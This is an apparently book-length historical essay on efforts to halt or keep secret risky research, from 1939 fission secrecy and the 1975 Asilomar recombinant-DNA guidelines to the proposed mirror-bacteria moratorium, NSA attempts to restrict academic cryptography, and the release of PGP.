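The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but real research groups read the same papers, apply to the same funders and watch each other. If all 20 always chose alike, the halt would be as reliable as any one of them, 95 per cent. Talking can link the groups' decisions in this way and can also lower p. If a meeting cuts p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the halt's chance of holding rises from 36 to 82 per cent, even if the groups still decide separately. But a group that learns at the meeting that a rival is close to a result may hurry to get there first. AI company staff who call for slower development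 face the same difficulty.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some people break a halt on research for money or fame. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a halt can fail even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. In the paper's model, an initiative has the same true value to the world whoever undertakes it. Each group estimates that value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

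Suppose a harmful project has V* = −1, and the groups' errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group mistakes the project for a good one when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58 per cent. In effect, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

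Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their information or leave the decision to the group. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote among the five would approve the harmful project about 3 per cent of the time, because at least three would have to be wrong. Groups that cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for four groups is for each to act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

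The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. One answer is that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage, like the grazier who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, points out that people who allow for their own fallibility will act cautiously anyway. That is true, but a halt lasts only if even the least cautious member holds back. The case for deferring to the group also seems much stronger for an organism that can reproduce than for a leaked document, because nobody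 can recall the organism if the person who released it was wrong.

### Fission secrecy, 1939 and 1940

Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. Over the next six years, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea. After the news of fission broke in January 1939, Szilard meant to ask Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet too, but a bad cold delayed him. By Ord's account, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, so by the time Szilard recovered, he needed more people to agree.

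Fermi disliked secrecy. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) relates that he thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and take precautions. Szilard recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back if others did.

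Joliot would not agree to hold back his results. His group published in *Nature* on 18 March, and in early April he cabled that he had considered the American proposal and meant to go on publishing. He had some reason to think the secret was already out, since American newspapers had reported related work. His second paper, on 22 April, reported how many neutrons fission released and showed that there were enough to sustain a chain reaction. On 24 April, two Hamburg scientists wrote to the German War Ministry about a new explosive, and on 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission. The Columbia group saw no point in staying silent alone and published too.

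Szilard then proposed a scheme that required less sacrifice from physicists. They would send their papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt established their claim to the discovery, and editors would hold back the sensitive ones. Some journals adopted it, and in 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit got a committee of the National Research Council to review doubtful papers for American editors. Smyth's official history calls the arrangement voluntary and very successful. It needed the cooperation of only a handful of editors, while the first appeal had needed every physicist to agree. The war had also changed people's minds, and soon most American physicists were doing military work and had little to submit.

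There was at least one damaging leak. In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. British physicists protested its publication. In Berlin, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker used published American work to suggest to the German army that a reactor could make a new explosive.

Graphite is the clearest case in which secrecy may have helped. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. It is uncertain whether publication would have changed this. Mark Walker has argued that German army scientists knew impurities were to blame and thought purer graphite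 too expensive. In any case, Germany never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

Outsiders can easily see a halt on publication, and a rival can learn from it. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union noticed that fission papers had become rare in *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that the subject had military importance, and pressed Moscow harder. One of them, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. By then Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb, so the missing papers may only have strengthened a case that Moscow had from better sources.

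Szilard also tried to use his own silence as leverage. In March 1940 he drafted a letter for Einstein to sign, warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a uranium chain reaction could work unless the government supported the research. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls this "political blackmail" and reports that the money soon arrived. The threat seems less effective given the dates, since the committee's first grant came a month before the letter and the Columbia contract came eight months after it. The letter probably helped bring about another meeting with the uranium committee in April. The threat was also hard to believe, because Szilard feared a German bomb more than almost anyone else did, and publishing would have helped the Germans. He never carried it out, and the paper stayed secret until after the war.

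### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists in the 1970s went further than Szilard and stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the result escaped and infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

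In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* and other journals. They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. They promised an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly how long they would have to wait.

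The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. About 140 people attended, nearly all of them life scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment:

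| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Closed doors, limited access and warning signs |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards, and safety cabinets for handling organisms |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, treated exhaust air and showers on leaving |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the host bacterium would survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, the strain had to be so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million would pass on the inserted DNA in the wild, and EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Scientists could use a lower level of physical containment if they used a higher level of biological containment, and vice versa. Random fragments of primate DNA, for instance, needed either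 P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines banned some experiments altogether.

Biologists had several reasons to comply. Only a few laboratories had the skills and materials in 1974, and the letter's signatories ran some of the best of them, so they would share the sacrifice they were asking for. One signatory, Stanley Cohen, supplied other laboratories with a widely used plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) and asked recipients to promise not to use it for certain hazardous combinations. Hardly any companies were yet trying to make money from the technique. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill. After June 1976, a laboratory that broke the rules could also lose its NIH grants.

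Some researchers still broke the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved in principle but not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the clones when they realised the plasmid was not certified, and started again with a permitted plasmid. The public learned of the breach months later from a report in *Science*. A halt like this depends on people in the same field talking about one another's work.

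The NIH guidelines also helped prevent a federal law. They did not bind private companies, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with power over all of it. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, citing the guidelines as a working alternative and new evidence that the laboratory strains of *E. coli* survived poorly in people. None of the bills passed, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. The lobbying and the new evidence both weakened the case for a law, so the guidelines alone might not have been enough.

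The organisers of Asilomar left out most of the people who would live near the laboratories, and kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing on the research planned at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week throughout the autumn, while the research faced the threat of a complete ban. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Issues in Science and Technology concludes from this that the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a longer public process. That seems a fair description of the rules, but the halt came before any legislature had taken an interest, when only the scientists could have started it.

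The halt held, but it is hard to say whether it prevented any harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and some who signed the letter, including James Watson, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. Bird flu researchers used the same basic design in 2012, when they announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the H5N1 virus spread more easily. They extended the pause to about a year while governments worked on their policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) lists it among the later moratoria.

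### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Biologists later tried to restrain the use of CRISPR, a much cheaper technique that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Researchers first adapted it for editing genes in 2012. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee.

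In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had safe ways to stop it reaching a child. A third edited baby was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

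This halt lacked most of what had helped in 1974. Many laboratories could use CRISPR, and fertility clinics all over the world could implant an embryo. If 1,000 groups had each had a one in 1,000 chance of going ahead, there would have been only a 37 per cent chance that none did. The halt's terms were also loose. The National Academies had said in a 2017 report that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited the report in defending his work. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some advised him against going ahead, but none spoke out publicly. Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation caused by a lack of transparency.

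He Jiankui partly fits the model of a well-meaning optimist because he seems to have expected praise, but he also wanted to be first. He was imprisoned only after the babies were born, though his sentence may have deterred others. The harm he did was confined to a few families, but a single defector could do far more damage with an organism that spreads.

### Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, before anyone could make a mirror bacterium, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that it could escape many defences of people, animals and plants, because immune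 systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and might spread through ecosystems with few enemies. The scientists also argue that safeguards built into the organism would not be enough, since someone else could engineer them out.

The group included researchers who had once hoped to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, dropped her own work towards one after studying the risks, as Common Dreams reported. They put the capability at least a decade away and asked for limits on several steps towards it:

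- Funders should refuse to support any attempt to make a mirror organism.
- Nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components.
- Work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make long-lasting drugs, should continue.

Some of the conditions for a halt on making mirror bacteria are unusually good. Reaching a mirror cell within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, so few groups could attempt it and even fewer could do it in secret. Chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a mirror bacterium, so a group would gain little by breaking the halt. But as the work gets cheaper, more groups will be able to attempt it, and they will all have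 to agree to the halt. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who signed the paper, told the American Association of Immunologists that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an accident could devastate the world (AAI (2025)).

Not everyone agrees. Another immunologist quoted by AAI complained that the analysis said too little about how the immune system might respond and about available drugs. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the decisive test would require building a mirror organism.

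The call has nevertheless gained official support. In 2025, participants at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly ruled out severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged countries to set up international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

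The strongest step came on 20 July 2026, when a policy barred federal money for creating mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report each year any dangerous experiments funded by others. Failing to recognise and report such work in a federally funded project can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for grants. But the ban covers only federal funding, and the policy states that stopping all such research would need a new law. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to issue detailed guidance.

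No binding global ban exists, and many of the rules don't cover privately funded research. Participants in two days of talks in Singapore that September had to take both facts into account. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the scientific progress since then. Chemists can now make large mirror proteins more efficiently, and in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Scientists still disagree about how many steps short of a living mirror cell research should stop. If only the last step were banned, many laboratories could get close to it, and the halt would then depend on every one of them holding back. Banning earlier steps would keep that number small, but it would also stop some of the work on drugs and synthetic cells that the 38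 scientists wanted to protect.

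## Publishing research the state wanted kept secret

A single publication can end a government's attempt to keep an idea secret, so officials have to prevent it. Unless the researchers agree not to publish, officials need a law that covers the idea and courts that will enforce it. The NSA had no such law in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing on cryptography.

### From the Diffie-Hellman paper to the Cornell symposium

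In 1975 a researcher funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic science, asked the foundation whether only the NSA had legal authority to fund cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such exclusive authority, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an account prepared for the National Academy of Sciences.

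Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their paper on public-key cryptography in November 1976, in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). An NSA official who knew of GCHQ's secret work on the same method had already concluded in an October memorandum that "Non-Secret Encryption", the British name for it, was "a 'SECRET' no longer" (Bomgardner, *Non-Secret Encryption*). The agency accepted that the two men had used no classified material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. Hellman had tried to avoid a clash by asking NSA staff which subjects to stay away from. They would not tell him, perhaps because a list would itself have revealed something secret.

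In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the IEEE, wrote to the institute, giving only his home address. The IEEE was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October, where Hellman's group would present new work. Meyer pointed out that federal arms-export rules covered cryptography, and warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote, as Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports.

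Journalists at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The NSA's internal history, since declassified, also says that Meyer "took matters into his own hands". But it shows that he had been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was looking hard for a way to stop cryptography from going public.

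Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Schwartz concluded that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified research on codes. A broad reading of the Arms Export Control Act could treat a public talk as an arms export, but a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Schwartz believed the group could legally publish. Hellman remembers him adding that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

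The symposium session took place three days later, on 10 October. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig would normally have presented their own papers. Schwartz advised against it because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, as they were not Stanford employees, and because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave the talk, and the government took no action.

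If the researchers had withdrawn their papers, Meyer's threat would have worked without a judge considering whether the law supported him. They could use their right to publish partly because a wealthy university had agreed to defend them.

By then, silencing Stanford would not have suppressed the subject. In August 1977 *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system devised by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

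The government briefly had more success with inventors, because they needed it to grant them patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government lifted the orders in June and October 1978.

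### Inman's three options

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. He was puzzled that young academics cared about codes, since the only buyers he knew of outside governments were drug dealers, so he went to California to ask them. They told him that businesses would soon need encryption to protect their computer systems and that the government was not going to provide it, a problem the agency had not yet noticed.

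That autumn and winter, a committee of senior NSA officials gave Inman three options:

- Do nothing. Supporters of this option feared that any public argument would make foreign governments aware of the weaknesses in their codes and lead them to buy better equipment.
- Ask Congress for new powers.
- Seek voluntary cooperation from companies and universities.

Inman tried Congress first. The head of his legal team drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have let a new board restrict the spread of sensitive information for up to five years. Anyone who disobeyed would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The agency's history describes the draft as "basically dead on arrival". Many in Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and at about the same time President Carter signed a directive making the Commerce Department responsible for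 much of commercial cryptography.

Inman also tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where for an hour he and a suspicious faculty had "a dialogue of the deaf". Then a university official, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the risk to national security if Inman was telling the truth about it. That changed the conversation, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

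The group first considered requiring researchers to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA before publication. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It instead recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to journals. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only dissenter, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

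By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought only two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. The others may not all have been harmless, since the agency gained little by objecting to something the author could publish anyway. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein noted that cryptography suited the scheme unusually well, because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly worked with one another, and only one agency had the expertise to read their papers. Accounts differ on how long the review lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, while Inman recalled that it fell apart after about ten years because cryptography had found so many uses.

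### Why nuclear secrecy law was stronger

The Atomic Energy Act let the nuclear authorities act against private citizens by making ideas about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone had them. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. US courts rarely allow this kind of ban before publication, known as a prior restraint. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) argues that the government dropped the case because it was almost certain to lose. No court has ever ruled on whether the act's automatic secrecy is constitutional.

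Even if Congress had given the NSA a similar statute, the First Amendment would have made it hard to enforce. Hellman pointed out that researchers could give a hundred talks before submitting a paper. In May 1978, the Justice Department's lawyers told the White House that the export rules could not lawfully restrain publication, but they thought a compulsory review with strict safeguards might be allowed.

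The researchers also had powerful allies. Newspapers had their own interest in the freedom to publish, and Hellman recalled that the press was "all on our side". The NSA's history attributes much of the agency's trouble to timing, because the Watergate scandal and congressional investigations of the intelligence agencies had just made Americans suspicious of government spying. Businesses also wanted encryption, whereas they had no use for an atomic bomb. In 1971 a London bank had asked IBM how to secure the messages from its cash machines.

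### Influence through research grants

The NSA could also try to influence which research took place. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF to discuss its cryptography grants. The NSF agreed to send proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but it would still decide which to fund and would not accept an objection without reasons.

Such reviews could easily miss something important. The NSA had approved an NSF grant application from Rivest that was, according to the agency's own history, "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest used the money to develop RSA. The Office of Naval Research had also helped fund the work, and Inman got its director to promise that the office would consult the NSA on all such proposals in future.

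In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman objected, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him a grant that December, on condition that he report any results that might need to be classified and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. The university already sent the NSA its cryptography research when asking other experts for comment, and it thought the condition unnecessary. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

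The White House decided that both agencies should fund cryptography. The NSA started its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first applicants. A researcher who distrusted the NSA could apply to the other agency, so the NSA had much less leverage than it would have had as the only funder. The National Research Council found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. But funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so nobody can tell how many projects the NSA's advice stopped.

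### Is source code speech?

Researchers could now publish papers on encryption, but the export rules still treated encryption software as a weapon. In the 1990s three Americans went to court over source code, the text of a program in a language that programmers can read. A compiler turns this text into instructions that a computer can run. If source code is a form of speech, like a mathematical paper, a rule requiring a licence to publish it is a prior restraint.

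Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and officials said he needed one for the program, his paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. Philip Karn's case concerned Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. Anyone could export the book, with its printed source code, but the accompanying diskettes needed a licence, a distinction that the trade report *Federal Courts Split on Encryption* calls illogical. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post an encryption program on the internet (Fromer 2001, *Constitutional Law*).

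The judges disagreed:

| Case | First court | Appeal court |
|---|---|---|
| Karn | For the government, 1996 | Sent the case back in 1997 without overturning the ruling |
| Bernstein | For Bernstein, 1996 and 1997 | Two of three judges for Bernstein, May 1999; opinion withdrawn that September |
| Junger | For the government, 1998 | Ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, April 2000, and sent the case back |

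Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, rejected all of Karn's claims and called the case a classic example of how people can invoke the courts needlessly. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, sided with Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code much as economists use graphs, to express an idea precisely enough for others to test it. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to a person. Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until a compiler has translated it. She also thought the government's argument was too broad, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and officials could then use the same logic to restrict speech itself.

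Even if code is speech, the government may sometimes require a licence for it. Fletcher applied three conditions from an earlier Supreme Court case: officials must decide within a short, fixed time, applicants must be able to get quick court review, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The export rules gave officials 90 days, but the limit no longer applied if they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a final refusal.

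The third judge in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, T.G. Nelson, dissented. He argued that although people sometimes use encryption code to express ideas, exporting it is not normally an act of expression, so Bernstein could not challenge the rules as a whole. This argument is strong when applied to a company shipping a finished product to thousands of customers, but weaker when applied to a student who wants other cryptographers to check his method.

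New rules kept interrupting the cases. In December 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Karn's appeal court then told the lower court to reconsider, according to a government filing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and Bernstein had to add a new defendant to his lawsuit. In September 1999 most of the active judges on Bernstein's appeal court voted to rehear his case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The Commerce Department loosened the rules in January 2000, mainly for commercial reasons, before the larger panel had ruled. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the lower court to decide whether Junger could still challenge the revised rules. The government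 therefore never had to defend the old rules through to a final judgment, and the Supreme Court heard none of the three cases.

### Free research, little encryption

The researchers won the freedom to publish, and cryptography became an academic subject with its own journals and conferences. Britain's GCHQ did not reveal its own work on public-key cryptography until 1997.

Hellman came to dislike how he had made his decision. He recalled telling himself at the height of the dispute to forget about what was right, because he had "a tiger by the tail" and would never have more impact on society. Years later he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat, and he recognised that he too had decided first and found reasons afterwards. He thought he would still have done most of the same things. But researchers with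 a breakthrough want people to know about it, which is one more reason to worry when a single group decides for everybody whether to publish.

The damage was smaller than Inman had feared, largely because few people used the new methods. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Stanford Magazine. The limited damage is therefore only weak evidence that publishing strong encryption was safe for the NSA. After thieves later stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, Inman worried more about the lack of encryption.

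In 2000 Diffie and Landau estimated that encryption protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. This was partly because companies had to pay for encryption at the start but got most of the benefit only once nearly everyone used it. The government also slowed its spread by weakening the Data Encryption Standard and, above all, by controlling exports, which discouraged companies from making strong products even for Americans. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and had to design security into a product from the beginning. A separate, stronger version for the home market would have cost extra and shown foreign customers that they were getting something worse.

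## Releasing encryption without permission, and the end of key escrow

In 1992 the US government set an official strength for that weaker product. The NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on quick export approval for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Anything stronger usually needed a munitions licence. According to Diffie and Landau, getting one could take weeks or months, longer than many buyers would wait. The seller also had to name the final customer, and a company that sold through dealers often didn't know who that was. Officials could refuse a licence even when the customer could buy the same thing from a foreign firm. Many companies therefore settled for 40-bit keys in the products they sold in the US as well as abroad.

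Trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work as trying every 40-bit key, because the key is 16 bits longer. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key, but a determined attacker would use a faster machine. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a researcher at Bell-Northern Research in Ottawa, designed one with 57,000 special chips that would cost $1 million and could try every 56-bit key in seven hours. That October, Philip Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that Wiener's design proved even 56 bits were no longer enough (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, 1993).

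The table extends both estimates to other key lengths that came up in the dispute, assuming each key takes the same time to test.

| Key length | Where it came up | One 1992 personal computer | Wiener's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick export approval from 1992 | 1 month | 0.4 seconds |
| 56 bits | Data Encryption Standard | 5,500 years | 7 hours |
| 64 bits | Escrow plans after Clipper | 1.4 million years | 75 days |
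| 80 bits | Clipper chip | 92 billion years | 13,000 years |
| 128 bits | What customers wanted by 1998 | 26 trillion trillion years | 4 billion billion years |

Even 40-bit encryption could cause trouble for the NSA, because its equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether an intercepted message is worth recording. If a few per cent of the world's messages had used weak encryption, the agency would have had to store far too many of them.

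### How PGP got out

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill saying that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law authorised it (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). The passage only expressed an opinion of Congress and would not have banned anything, but Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, thought a ban might follow. He was writing an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and he hurried to release it while that was still legal, missing five mortgage payments in the first half of the year.

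PGP encrypts each message with a new random key, using a fast conventional cipher. It then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, so that only the recipient can recover it, and sends the encrypted message and key together. Zimmermann took the methods from published research. His contribution was a free program that ran on an ordinary computer.

On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists around the world used. The other, Kelly Goen, put it on bulletin boards around the United States and on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann wrote in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he had believed this label controlled where the posting went. It was only advice to readers, and the program quickly spread abroad.

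Zimmermann was more open about his hopes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021). He had wanted PGP to reach people all over the world who needed protection from their own governments, but he could not say so while prosecutors were looking for evidence of intent. The two accounts are slightly awkward together but compatible, because he could have hoped that PGP would spread abroad while taking care not to export it himself.

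No law stopped Americans from giving encryption software to one another, so the legal dispute was over whether posting PGP on the internet counted as exporting it. The answer made little practical difference, since one foreign reader with a copy could spread it abroad. Volunteers overseas adapted the program to other computers and translated it. The second version came out in September 1992 in about ten languages, with much better cryptography. By late 1994, very little of Zimmermann's own code remained. Amnesty International was using PGP to protect its people overseas.

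But most people never used it. Mitch Kapor, who helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recalled that only a technical expert could use it.

### The investigation and the book

The US Customs Service opened a formal investigation in early 1993, about two months before the White House announced its own encryption plan. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, think someone may have encouraged the investigation to clear the way for that plan, though they have no direct evidence. A federal grand jury in San Jose took up the case. The threat of prosecution also worried other contributors. When Zimmermann thanked his volunteers in print in 1994, he left out Hal Finney, who lived in the United States, because naming him did not seem safe.

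If the investigation was meant to limit PGP's spread, it was a mistake. Zimmermann had expected a corporate-backed rival standard to crush his program, and he credited the authorities with making it famous.

His supporters then made the export rules look absurd. Bruce Schneier's printed source code could already leave the country freely, so in 1995 MIT Press published all of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. Zimmermann (1995), in his *Author's preface to the book*, said openly that readers could scan it back into a computer. Before publishing, the press asked the State Department whether it objected. Abelson (1996), a computer scientist at MIT, reported that the department never replied. A reply would have forced officials either to try to ban a book or to concede that anyone could legally send PGP abroad by post.

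Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason in their letter, which Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, copied into *Dubois' email announcement of the investigations end*. Diffie and Landau suspect it was because of the book. Dubois offered other possible reasons in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*. Zimmermann might have broken no law, or the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put PGP on the internet himself, which would have complicated any trial. Dubois warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal.

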